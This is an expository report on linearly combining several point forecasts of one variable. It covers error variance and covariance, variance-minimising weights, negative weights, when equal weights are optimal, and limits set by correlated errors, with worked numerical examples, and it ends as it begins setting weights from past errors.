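# Linear combination of several forecasts of one variable

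## Several forecasts of one quantity

Forecast combination merges several forecasts of the same quantity into one. A central bank may have three models of next year's inflation and a survey of fifty economists. A retailer may have a statistical forecast of sales and the sales manager's own figure. The simplest way to get a single number is to average the forecasts. Most of the literature studies a slightly more complex method, which is to multiply each forecast by a weight and add up the results.

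Combining forecasts is routine in economics. Surveys run by the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research have produced composite forecasts of the US economy since 1968, as Clemen (1989) noted in *Combining forecasts*, a review with an annotated bibliography of more than 200 works. An "expert" here is any person, survey respondent, institution or statistical model that supplies a forecast. The experts all forecast the same variable, and each gives a point forecast, which is a single number without a range or probability attached. This report takes the individual forecasts as given and does not examine how the experts arrived at them. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of fifty years of this work, does the same.

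### Errors, bias and weights

Call the outcome $y$ and the forecast of expert $i$ $f_i$, with $p$ experts in all. The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, $e_i = y - f_i$, so a positive error means that the forecast was too low. The average of an expert's errors over a long run of forecasts is the bias, and an expert whose errors average zero is unbiased. Unbiased does not mean accurate, since misses of +20 and −20 in turn also average zero. The usual measure of accuracy is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared errors. The error variance is the average squared distance of the errors from their own mean, and the three quantities fit together:

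$$\text{MSE} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

An expert whose errors alternate between 3 and 5 has a bias of 4, an error variance of 1 and an MSE of 17. If an expert is unbiased, the MSE equals the error variance.

The combined forecast is the weighted sum

$$f_c = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_p f_p, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_p = 1.$$

The plain average sets every weight to $1/p$. Using only one expert's forecast sets its weight to 1 and the others to 0. Weights can also be negative, and *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) allows this in a version of the same set-up. When the weights sum to one, the error of the combined forecast, $e_c = y - f_c$, is the same weighted sum of the individual errors, $w_1 e_1 + \dots + w_p e_p$, so a combination of unbiased forecasts is itself unbiased.

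### Why averaging can help

Suppose two experts forecast 90 and 110, and the outcome is 102. The experts miss by 12 and 8, but the average of their forecasts, 100, misses by 2. Most of the error cancels because one forecast is too low and the other is too high.

Now suppose they forecast 110 and 120 and the outcome is again 102. The average is 115, which misses by 13, while the better expert misses by 8. Both forecasts were too high, so their errors did not cancel. Even so, the average forecast's miss is no larger than the experts' typical miss, because their misses of 8 and 18 average 13.

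Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, use "bracketing" for cases where two judges' estimates fall on different sides of the truth. If this happens even once, averaging the estimates gives a smaller mean absolute error than the average judge's. In their experiments, people often missed this and believed that averaging two judges' estimates is only as accurate as the average judge.

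With squared errors one can say exactly how much averaging gains. Write $\bar f$ for the plain average of the $p$ forecasts and split each expert's error into two parts, the error of the average and the expert's distance from the average:

$$y - f_i = (y - \bar f) - (f_i - \bar f).$$

Square both sides and average over the experts. The right-hand side gives the squared error of the average, plus the average squared distance from the average, minus a cross term, $2(y - \bar f)$ times the average of $(f_i - \bar f)$. But distances from an average always sum to zero, so the cross term disappears. Rearranging,

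$$(y - \bar f)^2 = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} (y - f_i)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} (f_i - \bar f)^2.$$

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the spread of the forecasts. In the first case the squared errors are 144 and 64, which average 104. Each forecast lies 10 from the average, so the spread is 10² = 100, and the squared error of the average is 104 − 100 = 4, the square of 2. In the second case the same calculation gives 194 − 25 = 169, the square of 13.

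This result is algebraic and holds for every outcome, with no assumption about bias or probability. The machine-learning literature usually credits it to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), whose *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* calls the spread "ambiguity". *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) shows line by line that the same steps work for unequal weights, where the combination's squared error equals the weighted average of the experts' squared errors minus the weighted spread. If no weight is negative, the spread cannot be negative, so the combination's squared error is never larger than that weighted average, but this is not guaranteed when some weights are negative.

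Forecasts that disagree more do not always have a more accurate average, because moving a forecast away from the others usually changes its own error too. The identity alone does not show whether the spread or the average squared error will change more. If the forecast of 110 in the first example were 150, the spread would rise from 100 to 900, but the average squared error would rise from 104 to 1,224, and the average would miss by 18. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) raises this objection to the political scientist Scott Page's argument that large diversity implies small error. Kang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Forecast with Forecasts*, conclude that a more diverse pool gives better accuracy, but their argument compares combinations with the same average error.

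### Errors over many forecasts

The experts' errors have to be compared over many outcomes, because a single outcome gives little information about them. It matters in particular whether the experts tend to err together. The covariance of two experts' errors, $\sigma_{ij}$, is the average product of their errors (after subtracting any bias). It is positive if they tend to be too high or too low at the same time. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations, which are the square roots of the variances, gives the correlation $\rho_{ij}$, which runs from −1 to 1.

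The error covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is the table of all these numbers, with the error variances $\sigma_i^2$ on the diagonal and the covariances off it. For two experts,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_1^2 & \sigma_{12} \\ \sigma_{12} & \sigma_2^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

To get the error variance of a combined forecast, multiply each entry by the weight of its row and the weight of its column, and add everything up. In matrix notation this is $w'\Sigma w$. For two experts it comes to

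$$w_1^2\sigma_1^2 + w_2^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w_1w_2\sigma_{12}.$$

If two unbiased experts each have an error variance of 100 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 50. The error variance of their plain average is a quarter of the sum of the entries in the covariance matrix, (100 + 50 + 50 + 100)/4 = 75. With uncorrelated errors it would be 50. With a correlation of 0.9 it would be 95, barely below the 100 of a single expert, and with a correlation of −1 the average would be a perfect forecast.

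More experts help, but less and less. If all $p$ experts have the same error variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, the plain average has error variance

$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{p}.$$

Only the second term shrinks as the number of experts grows. With the numbers above, ten experts bring the variance down to 55, and adding more cannot bring it below 50. Adding a second expert achieves half of the possible reduction, and adding a third brings the total to two thirds. This fits an experiment by Libby and Blashfield (1978), listed by Clemen, in which most of the improvement came from combining the first two or three judges.

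Real experts' forecasts are often highly correlated. Wang and colleagues point out that forecasts seldom fall on opposite sides of the outcome, because forecasters use similar methods and overlapping information. In Fildes and Fitzgerald's 1983 study of balance-of-payments forecasting, listed in Clemen's bibliography, the correlations among three judgmental forecasters ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. If two equally accurate experts have error correlations that high, averaging their forecasts cuts the MSE by 2.5 to 10.5 percent. Fildes and Fitzgerald did better by adding statistical time-series models to the judgmental forecasts.

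### Combining, selecting and pooling information

J. M. Bates and Clive Granger began *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969, reprinted in Granger 2001) by discussing the alternative to combining forecasts, which is to use only the best expert's forecast. They thought this unwise if the aim is a good forecast, because the discarded forecast "nearly always contains some useful independent information", though they allowed that it has some merit if the aim is analysis. One forecast may use variables that the other ignores, or the two may use the same data but assume a different form of relationship between the variables. Bates and Granger warned that in the second case a combination does not necessarily beat the better forecast.

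Their own example of the second kind, which shows why the warning was needed, concerns an index of output in the British gas, electricity and water industries. One model fits a straight line to past output, the other an exponential curve, and each year from 1950 to 1965 both models forecast the next figure. Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, gives the recalculated errors. The squared errors add up to 263.3 for the straight line and 84.4 for the exponential. Combining the forecasts, with a weight of 0.16 on the straight line and 0.84 on the exponential, reduces the sum to 78.8, even though most people would discard the straight line. In 1960 the straight line was 1.9 too low and the exponential 2.1 too high, and the combination missed by about 1.5. In 1962 both were too low, and the combination did worse than the exponential alone.

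The gain is about 7 percent, which is flattering because the 0.16 was chosen in hindsight, using all sixteen errors. A simpler explanation for the gain is that the exponential model forecast too high on average and the straight line too low, so mixing them offset the two biases. When each forecast is corrected by adding the average of its past errors, the exponential model alone scores 77.0, and mixing in any positive share of the corrected straight line makes the score worse. The weights also matter. Based on the published errors, a plain average of the two uncorrected forecasts would have scored about 110, which is much better than the straight line but clearly worse than the exponential model.

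Selecting a single forecast is sometimes better than combining several. Clemen lists a 1987 study by Bohara, McNown and Batts in which combinations of macroeconomic forecasts could do worse than a single forecast, particularly one much more precise than the rest. But it is hard to know in advance which forecast that will be. Wang and colleagues identify three sources of uncertainty in choosing a single model: the data, the estimated parameters and the form of the model.

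A more fundamental objection is that if two forecasts contain different information, somebody should put all of it into one good model. This is correct in principle, and Granger himself showed in 1989 how much information a plain average can lose. In a small example in the spirit of his argument, four analysts all know that a firm's ordinary sales will be 100. Each has also heard of a different extra order of 8, so each forecasts 108, and the average is also 108. Someone who knew of all four orders would forecast 132, but the average includes only a quarter of each order. Clements explains that the full answer can be recovered with a fifth forecast based only on the shared information, which here would be 100. Adding up the four forecasts and subtracting three times the fifth gives 432 − 300 = 132. The weights 1, 1, 1, 1 and −3 sum to one, and the negative weight stops the combination from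 counting the shared 100 four times.

In practice, the person combining forecasts rarely has the information behind them. Survey respondents, for example, submit only a number. Clemen records that the statistical establishment of the 1970s disliked combining forecasts this way because many critics thought a successful combination only proved that the individual models were misspecified. The critics were probably right about the models, but that did not mean anyone could build the correct one in time.

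Forecast combination also differs from model averaging, though some authors use the terms interchangeably. In model averaging, a statistician accounts for uncertainty about the model as part of the estimation, typically by fitting several candidate models and averaging their estimates or predictions. Wang and colleagues define forecast combination more narrowly as merging finished forecasts, whatever produced them. One of those forecasts may come from model averaging. To set weights from experience, the combiner needs only the experts' past forecasts and the outcomes.

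### The history up to 1969

The idea of combining estimates is much older than the forecasting literature. According to Clemen, Laplace derived a formula in 1818 for combining two estimates of a regression coefficient, but judged it unusable because the distribution of the errors was unknown.

The best-known early case is Francis Galton's 1907 analysis of 787 entries in a competition to guess the dressed weight of an ox at an English livestock show. Galton preferred the median, the middle guess, and reported it as 1,207 pounds against a true weight of 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's papers and found small errors in both figures. The median was 1,208 and the ox weighed 1,197, so the median missed by 11 pounds. The mean, which Galton gave only in reply to a reader's letter, was 1,197, exactly the ox's weight. The standard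 deviation of the guesses was about 62 pounds. By the identity above, all of the average squared error came from this spread, and averaging removed it. The exact match must be partly luck, and a single competition provides no track records from which to calculate combination weights.

Psychologists were the next to study combined judgments. In 1924 Kate Gordon asked people to put objects in order of weight and found that the averaged order was more accurate than the average person's, and at least as good as the best individual's. Critics took some twenty years to establish that the effect was statistical and not psychological, though that makes it no less useful for forecasting. Klugman reported in 1947 that soldiers' guesses of when the Second World War would end were substantially more accurate when combined. Separately, statisticians worked on how to choose weights. Clemen lists Edgerton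 and Kolbe (1936) and Horst (1938), whose criteria now look odd, and Halperin (1961), who minimised squared error. The forecasting researchers of the early 1970s seem not to have known this work.

Work on combining forecasts proper began in the 1960s. Barnard (1963) averaged two statistical forecasts of world airline traffic, and Clements reports that the average had a smaller error variance than either forecast alone. In 1967 Crane and Crotty proposed combining forecasts by regression, and Zarnowitz noted that the average of several forecasts of US national product performed well. Reid (1968) combined three estimates of gross domestic product using their error variances and covariances, and in a 1969 doctoral thesis at Nottingham worked out the mathematics for more than two forecasts. Reid's combinations gave small improvements in some cases but were often worse than the best single forecast.

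Bates and Granger's article appeared in *Operational Research Quarterly* the same year. Clemen calls it the earliest paper with a general analytical model for combining forecasts. Barnard had taken a simple average of the airline forecasts, but Bates and Granger used the forecasts' past errors to set the weights.

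## The weights that minimise error variance

Bates and Granger wanted the weights that minimise the error variance of the combined forecast. Basic calculus gives these weights if the experts' error variances and covariances are known. The theory assumes they are, but in practice they have to be estimated from past errors, which causes most of the difficulties in applying the method.

### Why the weights sum to one

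If the weights did not sum to one, the error of the combined forecast would depend on the level of the outcome. Each forecast equals the outcome minus the expert's error, $f_i = y - e_i$, so for any weights at all

$$y - \sum_{i=1}^{p} w_i f_i = \sum_{i=1}^{p} w_i e_i + \Big(1 - \sum_{i=1}^{p} w_i\Big)\, y.$$

With unbiased experts, the weighted sum of the errors averages zero. The last term averages zero only if the weights sum to one or the outcome averages zero. If outcomes average 100 and the weights sum to 0.9, the combined forecast will be 10 too low on average. For this reason, Chan and Pauwels (2015), in *Is it optimal to combine forecast with a simple average?*, consider only weights that sum to one.

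If the experts' biases are known and constant, adding a constant to the combined forecast removes its bias, as Elliott (2011) does in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*. For example, if one expert is 3 too low on average, another is 1 too high, and each has a weight of one half, their combination is 1 too low on average, and adding 1 corrects it. The constant doesn't affect the error variance, so the weights only have to minimise $w'\Sigma w$.

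### Two experts

With a weight of $w$ on expert 1 and $1-w$ on expert 2, the two-expert variance formula becomes

$$V(w) = w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\sigma_{12}.$$

This is a parabola in $w$. It equals $\sigma_2^2$ at $w=0$, where expert 2 has all the weight, and $\sigma_1^2$ at $w=1$. At the lowest point the derivative is zero:

$$2w\sigma_1^2 - 2(1-w)\sigma_2^2 + 2(1-2w)\sigma_{12} = 0.$$

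Collecting the terms in $w$ gives the variance-minimising weights,

$$w_1 = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \sigma_{12}}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\sigma_{12}}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_{12}}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\sigma_{12}}.$$

The denominator, $D$ for short, is the variance of $e_1 - e_2$. Both errors refer to the same outcome, so $e_1 - e_2 = f_2 - f_1$, and $D$ is also the variance of the gap between the two forecasts. It is positive unless the forecasts always differ by the same amount. The second derivative of $V$ is $2D$, so the solution is a minimum. Putting the weights back into $V$ gives the smallest variance,

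$$V^* = \frac{\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2 - \sigma_{12}^2}{D}.$$

Suppose the better of two experts has an error variance of 4 (standard deviation 2) and the weaker one has an error variance of 9 (standard deviation 3). If their errors are uncorrelated, the better expert's weight is 9/13 = 0.692 and the combination has an error variance of 36/13 = 2.77. If the correlation is 0.5, the covariance is 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3. The better expert's weight then rises to 6/7 = 0.857 and the combination's variance to 27/7 = 3.86, only a little below the better expert's 4. The plain average has a variance of 4.75 at this correlation, and it is worse than the better expert alone whenever the correlation is above 0.25.

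| Error correlation | Weight on better expert | Weight on weaker expert | Smallest variance | Variance of plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.632 | 0.368 | 1.42 | 1.75 |
| 0 | 0.692 | 0.308 | 2.77 | 3.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.857 | 0.143 | 3.86 | 4.75 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 5.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.235 | −0.235 | 3.81 | 5.65 |
| 0.95 | 2.063 | −1.063 | 2.19 | 6.10 |

The smallest variance in the table never exceeds 4. This has to be so, because giving the better expert a weight of 1 is one of the available choices, and the best choice cannot be worse than that. A little algebra shows how much the combination gains over expert 1:

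$$\sigma_1^2 - V^* = \frac{(\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_{12})^2}{D}.$$

The right-hand side is a square divided by a variance, so it cannot be negative. Swapping the subscripts gives the gain over expert 2. The gain over the better expert is zero only if the covariance equals that expert's variance. In this example, that means a covariance of 4 and a correlation of 2/3.

Chan and Pauwels prove that no combination can beat the best single model if every other model's error is the best model's error plus independent noise. Under that assumption, the covariance between the best model's error and any other model's error equals the variance of the best model's error. Their result therefore covers only the borderline case in which the best model should have all the weight.

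The parabola also shows the cost of using the wrong weight. Away from the minimum,

$$V(w) = V^* + (w - w_1)^2 D.$$

At a correlation of 0.5, where $D$ is 7, the weights in the plain average differ from the best weights by 0.357. This raises the error variance by 0.357² × 7 = 0.89, from 3.86 to 4.75. An error of 0.1 in the weight would add only 0.07. If two forecasts are usually close together, $D$ is small and the choice of weights hardly matters unless they are very far off.

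### What a negative weight does

The weaker expert's weight has the numerator $\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_{12}$, so it becomes negative when the covariance exceeds the better expert's variance. Since $\sigma_{12} = \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$, this happens when $\rho > \sigma_1/\sigma_2$, or 2/3 in the example. In *The forecast combination puzzle*, Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues attribute negative weights to a high positive correlation combined with a large difference in reliability.

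To see what the negative weight does, write the combination as expert 1's forecast plus an adjustment:

$$f_c = f_1 + w_2(f_2 - f_1).$$

A positive $w_2$ moves the combined forecast from expert 1's towards expert 2's, and a negative one moves it away. Suppose expert 1, the better forecaster, predicts 100 and expert 2 predicts 103. If 100 is too low, the combined forecast should be higher than 100, so $w_2$ should be positive. If both forecasts are too high, with expert 2's further off, the combined forecast should be lower than 100, so $w_2$ should be negative.

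The ratio $\sigma_{12}/\sigma_1^2$ helps to decide between these explanations. It is the amount by which the weaker expert typically misses, in the same direction, for each unit of the better expert's error. At a correlation of 0.5 the ratio is 3/4. The weaker expert shares only part of the better expert's error, so the forecast of 103 is mild evidence that 100 is too low, and the combined forecast is 100.4. At a correlation of 0.8 the ratio is 4.8/4 = 1.2, so when the better expert is 1 too high, the weaker one is typically 1.2 too high. A forecast of 103 now suggests that both are too high, and the combined forecast is 99.3, below both forecasts.

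If the two experts' errors were perfectly correlated, for example, the weaker expert's error would always be 1.5 times the better expert's. If the outcome is 100 and the better expert forecasts 104, the weaker one forecasts 106. The gap between the forecasts is always half of the better expert's error, so anyone who knows this can work out the error and remove it. Weights of 3 on the better forecast and −2 on the weaker one do this, giving 3 × 104 − 2 × 106 = 100.

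Correlation is therefore not always harmful. Lecture notes from Southern Methodist University, *Combination of Forecasts*, recommend choosing the partner with the smaller positive covariance when two candidates are equally accurate. This advice is right up to the threshold, but wrong beyond it if negative weights are allowed. In the example, the smallest achievable variance rises to 4 at a correlation of 2/3, then falls to 2.19 at 0.95.

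In practice, exploiting such high correlations is risky. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, combined forecasts of US national product growth from four major econometric models, whose errors had pairwise correlations between 0.82 and 0.96. On one occasion the four forecasts ranged from 3.3 to 8.5 percent and actual growth was 6.8 percent. They estimated the weights from only five past errors per model, and got weights from −2.36 to 3.36 and a combined forecast of −9.0 percent. They chose this as one of the extreme cases, but it shows that negative weights can push a combined forecast far outside the range of the individual forecasts. Some forecasters therefore ban or limit negative weights.

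### More than two experts

Wang and colleagues credit Newbold and Granger (1974) with extending Bates and Granger's method to more than two forecasts. Dickinson (1975), in *Some Comments on the Combination of Forecasts*, then gave the exact expression for the weights, proved that the combination's error variance is no greater than that of any individual forecast, and explained why negative weights occur.

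The problem is to minimise $w'\Sigma w$ while keeping the sum of the weights at one. A Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, builds this condition into the function to minimise. With $\mathbf{1}$ for a column of ones, the function is

$$w'\Sigma w - 2\lambda(\mathbf{1}'w - 1).$$

Setting its derivatives with respect to the weights to zero gives

$$\Sigma w = \lambda\mathbf{1}.$$

This is a set of $p$ equations, one for each expert. The left-hand side of equation $i$ is $w_1\sigma_{i1} + \dots + w_p\sigma_{ip}$, which is the covariance between expert $i$'s error and the combined forecast's error. So at the minimum, the combined error has the same covariance with every expert's error. If it had a smaller covariance with one expert's error than with another's, shifting a little weight from the second expert to the first would reduce the variance.

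Multiplying both sides by the inverse of $\Sigma$ gives $w = \lambda\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}$. The weights sum to one only if $\lambda = 1/(\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1})$, so

$$w = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}.$$

Each forecast's weight is the sum of its row in the inverse covariance matrix, divided by the total of all the row sums. The smallest variance is $w'\Sigma w = \lambda w'\mathbf{1} = \lambda$, or one divided by that total.

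For the two experts with a correlation of 0.5,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 3 & 9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{27}\begin{pmatrix} 9 & -3 \\ -3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of the inverse sum to 6/27 and 1/27, so the weights are 6/7 and 1/7 and the variance is 27/7, as before. A third expert, with an error variance of 9 and errors unrelated to the others', adds a row that sums to 1/9, or 3/27. The weights become 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the variance falls to 2.7. The third expert gets three times the weight of the weaker of the original two, despite being no more accurate, because the weaker expert's errors partly repeat the better expert's.

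The equal covariances also give a short proof that the combination is at least as good as every expert. The variance of the difference between expert $i$'s error and the combined error is $\sigma_i^2 + \lambda - 2\lambda = \sigma_i^2 - \lambda$. A variance cannot be negative, so $\lambda$ cannot exceed $\sigma_i^2$. Claeskens and colleagues reach the same result with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. They also show that at most one expert can match the combination if the covariance matrix is invertible.

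If all the errors are uncorrelated, the weights are proportional to $1/\sigma_i^2$ and lie between zero and one. One can also use these weights when the errors are correlated, with some loss of accuracy. Claeskens and colleagues give an upper limit on this loss, which for two experts is a variance $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the smallest possible. The actual loss can be much smaller. In the 4-and-9 example with a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 33 percent above the minimum variance of 3.86, but the simpler weights of 0.692 and 0.308 give 4.05, which is only 5 percent above it. At a correlation of 0.8, they give 4.81, which is 26 percent above the minimum for that correlation.

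### Measurements and portfolios

The same formula solves an older problem in statistics. Suppose several instruments measure one unknown length, and their errors differ in size and may be correlated. A forecast is like one of these measurements, since it equals the outcome minus an error. Generalised least squares estimates the unknown quantity by choosing the value $\hat y$ that minimises

$$(f - \hat y\mathbf{1})'\,\Sigma^{-1}(f - \hat y\mathbf{1}),$$

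where $f$ is the column of forecasts. Without the $\Sigma^{-1}$ in the middle, this would be the ordinary sum of squared distances from $\hat y$, and the answer would be the plain average. The inverse matrix gives less influence to inaccurate measurements and to those that largely repeat others. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat y = \frac{\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}f}{\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}},$$

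which is exactly the variance-minimising combination. A length is a fixed number, whereas a future outcome is random, but with known weights this makes no difference because the calculation uses only the errors.

Clemen and Winkler also derive the formula by a Bayesian argument. They assume that the errors follow a joint normal distribution and that the person combining the forecasts has no prior view of the outcome. That person's expected value for the outcome, given the forecasts, is then the same weighted sum. The weights minimise error variance whether or not the errors are normal, but if they are, no other combination of the forecasts, linear or nonlinear, has a smaller MSE for someone without a prior view.

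Elliott points out that the same weights give the minimum-variance portfolio in finance. An investor divides one unit of money among several assets to minimise the variance of the total return, using the covariance matrix of the returns in place of $\Sigma$. A negative weight corresponds to selling an asset short. Investors usually care about the average return too, and may accept more variance to raise it. With unbiased forecasts there is no such trade-off, because every combination has an average error of zero.

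### When equal weights are exactly optimal

Elliott shows that the plain average has the smallest possible variance if and only if every row of $\Sigma$ has the same sum. This follows from the equation $\Sigma w = \lambda\mathbf{1}$. With equal weights, each entry of $\Sigma w$ is a row sum divided by $p$, and the equation requires all the entries to be equal.

For two experts, the rows sum to $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_{12}$ and $\sigma_2^2 + \sigma_{12}$, which are equal only if the error variances are equal, whatever the covariance. With more experts, equal variances and one common correlation are enough to make the row sums equal, but they are not necessary. Elliott gives an example with four equally accurate experts in which each expert's errors have one correlation with those of two colleagues and a different correlation with those of the third, yet all the rows have the same sum.

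Even the variances can differ. Take the experts with variances of 4 and 9 and a covariance of 3, and add one with a variance of 8 whose errors have a covariance of 4 with the better expert's and −1 with the weaker expert's:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 & 4 \\ 3 & 9 & -1 \\ 4 & -1 & 8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every row of the error covariance matrix sums to 11, so each expert should get a third of the weight, and the combination has an error variance of 11/3 = 3.67. The most accurate expert gets no extra weight because its errors covary more with the others'.

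Exactly equal row sums would be a coincidence in real data. Elliott argues that many covariance matrices have equal row sums, and that the plain average is nearly optimal for any matrix close to one of them.

### The limit set by shared errors

With equal error variances $\sigma^2$ and a common correlation $\rho$, the error variance of the plain average, $\sigma^2(\rho + (1-\rho)/p)$, never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. The rows of $\Sigma$ have equal sums in this case, so no other weights summing to one can do better. One can therefore ask how many independent experts would do equally well. The average of $n$ equally accurate experts with uncorrelated errors has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two variances equal gives

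$$n = \frac{p}{1 + (p-1)\rho}.$$

At a correlation of 0.6, ten experts are equivalent to 10/6.4 = 1.56 independent ones. A hundred are equivalent to 1.66, and no number of experts is equivalent to more than 1/0.6 = 1.67. Clemen and Winkler give the formula in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) and call the upper bounds "remarkably low". The bound is even lower at the correlations they found among the econometric models a year later. Four equally accurate models with a common correlation of 0.82, the lowest in that study, would be equivalent to 1.16 independent models. At 0.96, the highest, they would be equivalent to 1.03.

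Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, collected similar correlations from other fields, including 0.84 to 0.97 for sports forecasts and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. They also describe a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff forecast the number of advertising pages in *Time* magazine, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their judgments. These figures should be used with some care, because the formula requires the correlation between errors, and forecasts can be highly correlated when their errors are not. Two excellent forecasters will agree closely simply because both are close to the outcome.

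Broomell and Budescu explain the correlations between experts with a model in which all the experts see the same cues and each forms a weighted average of them, plus random noise. The correlation between experts increases with the number of cues, the correlation among the cues and the similarity of the experts' weights, and decreases with noise. Noise makes an erratic expert less correlated with the others but also less accurate, so the lower correlation alone is no reason to add that expert.

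Another source of shared error is events that no expert could have foreseen. Elliott writes each error as $e_i = \varepsilon + v_i$, where $\varepsilon$ is a shock common to every forecast and $v_i$ is the expert's own error. With weights that sum to one, the combined error is

$$e_c = \varepsilon + w_1v_1 + \dots + w_pv_p.$$

The combined forecast's error includes the whole shock $\varepsilon$, whatever the weights. As the number of experts grows, the error variances of the plain average and of the best combination both approach the variance of $\varepsilon$, as long as the experts' own errors have no strong common component.

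The size of the shock does not affect the weights either, a point Elliott and Liao (2025) use in *Combining Forecasts - On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights*. In the example with a covariance of 3, if the shared shock has a variance of 3, subtracting it from every entry of the covariance matrix leaves the better expert with an own-error variance of 1 and the weaker expert with 6, and no covariance. The inverse variances, 1 and 1/6, again give weights of 6/7 and 1/7. The combination's variance is 3 from the shock plus 6/7 from the experts' own errors, or about 3.86.

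At a correlation of 0.8 this split is impossible, because subtracting the covariance of 4.8 would leave the better expert with a negative variance. The shared error must therefore affect the weaker expert more strongly. A negative weight on the weaker expert can cancel some of this error, which is how the best combination reaches a variance of 3.81, below the covariance. This could happen if two models share a faulty assumption and one relies on it more heavily, but not if the shared error is a pure surprise, which would affect both equally.

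Survey data suggest that forecasters' errors are usually positively correlated. Elliott examined 1,229 pairs of forecasters of US real GDP in the quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters. Only one pair had a negative estimated error correlation, few had correlations below 0.4, and the most common values were close to 1.

### What the result assumes

Calling these weights "optimal" assumes that the experts are unbiased or have known biases, that the covariance matrix is known and stable, and that squared error is the right measure of how bad a forecast is.

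It is often reasonable to assume that professional forecasts are unbiased. Clemen and Winkler calculated 32 average errors for their four econometric models, one for each combination of model, horizon and variable. None differed significantly from zero at the 5 percent level, and correcting for the average errors made the combined forecasts slightly worse.

Assuming a known covariance matrix is much less realistic. Dickinson warned in *Some Statistical Results in the Combination of Forecasts* (1973) that unreliable estimates of the weights make it doubtful whether combining helps much in practice. The proof that the combination is never worse than the best expert applies only to the true variance-minimising weights, not to estimates of them.

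The stability of the covariances also matters, even if their past values are known perfectly. Suppose the correlation in the 4-and-9 example has always been 0.8, which gives weights of 1.235 and −0.235, and then drops to 0.5. The old weights now give a variance of 4.86, which is worse than the plain average (4.75) and the better expert alone (4).

The remaining assumption is squared-error loss, under which a forecast that is 5 too high is as bad as one that is 5 too low. Many users have different costs. A retailer might lose 3 euros on every unit of unmet demand but only 1 euro on every unsold unit. That retailer should order enough to meet demand three times out of four, so it should not want an unbiased forecast.

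This alone does not change the weights if the errors are jointly normal. The error of every combination is then normal too, and combinations differ only in the mean and spread of their errors. The retailer can add a constant to set the mean to whatever suits it, and a smaller spread is still better. At a correlation of 0.5, the retailer would still combine the experts' forecasts with weights of 6/7 and 1/7, which gives an error standard deviation of 1.96, and then add 0.674 × 1.96 = 1.32 units to the result.

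Elliott and Timmermann (2004), in *Optimal forecast combinations under general loss functions and forecast error distributions*, found that the best weights can depend strongly on both the asymmetry of the loss and the skewness of the errors. According to the abstract of their working paper, this dependence can overturn the usual finding that equal weights do better than estimated ones.

Suppose expert A's forecast is 1 too high nine times out of ten and 9 too low the tenth time, while expert B's is 1 too low nine times out of ten and 9 too high the tenth time. Both forecasts are unbiased with an error variance of 9, and their errors are independent. Giving each forecast half the weight minimises expected squared error and cuts the error variance to 4.5.

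The retailer does best by giving B all the weight, even though the two experts have the same error variance and averaging their forecasts would halve it. Adding 1 to B's forecast makes it exactly right nine times out of ten and 10 too high the tenth time, at an average cost of 1 euro. Subtracting 1 from A's forecast also makes it exactly right nine times out of ten, but 10 too low the tenth time, at an average cost of 3 euros. The plain average of the two forecasts is 5 too low 9 percent of the time, 5 too high 9 percent of the time and otherwise exact. It costs 1.80 euros on average, and adding a constant cannot reduce this.

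## Setting the weights from past errors

The variance-minimising formula needs the error covariance matrix, which is unknown in practice, so the combiner has to set the weights using only the experts' past forecasts and the outcomes. Granger (2001) recalled that after a simple average of two airline forecasts had succeeded, a weighted combination was the obvious thing to try next.

Bates and Granger set out what a good weighting rule should do. If the experts' relative accuracy is stable, the weights should on average approach the best ones as the record grows. If one expert becomes permanently better or worse, the weights should adapt quickly. The weights should also vary only a little around their best values. The last two aims conflict, because a rule that reacts quickly to a real change also reacts to a run of bad luck.

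### Five rules

Wang and colleagues state Bates and Granger's rules for any number of experts. Let $e_{i,t}$ be expert $i$'s error in period $t$, and let $T$ be the latest period with a known outcome.

The simplest rule adds up each expert's squared errors over a window of the $\nu$ most recent periods, and makes the weights inversely proportional to the totals:

$$w_i = \frac{1/S_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{p} 1/S_j}, \qquad S_i = \sum_{t=T-\nu+1}^{T} e_{i,t}^2.$$

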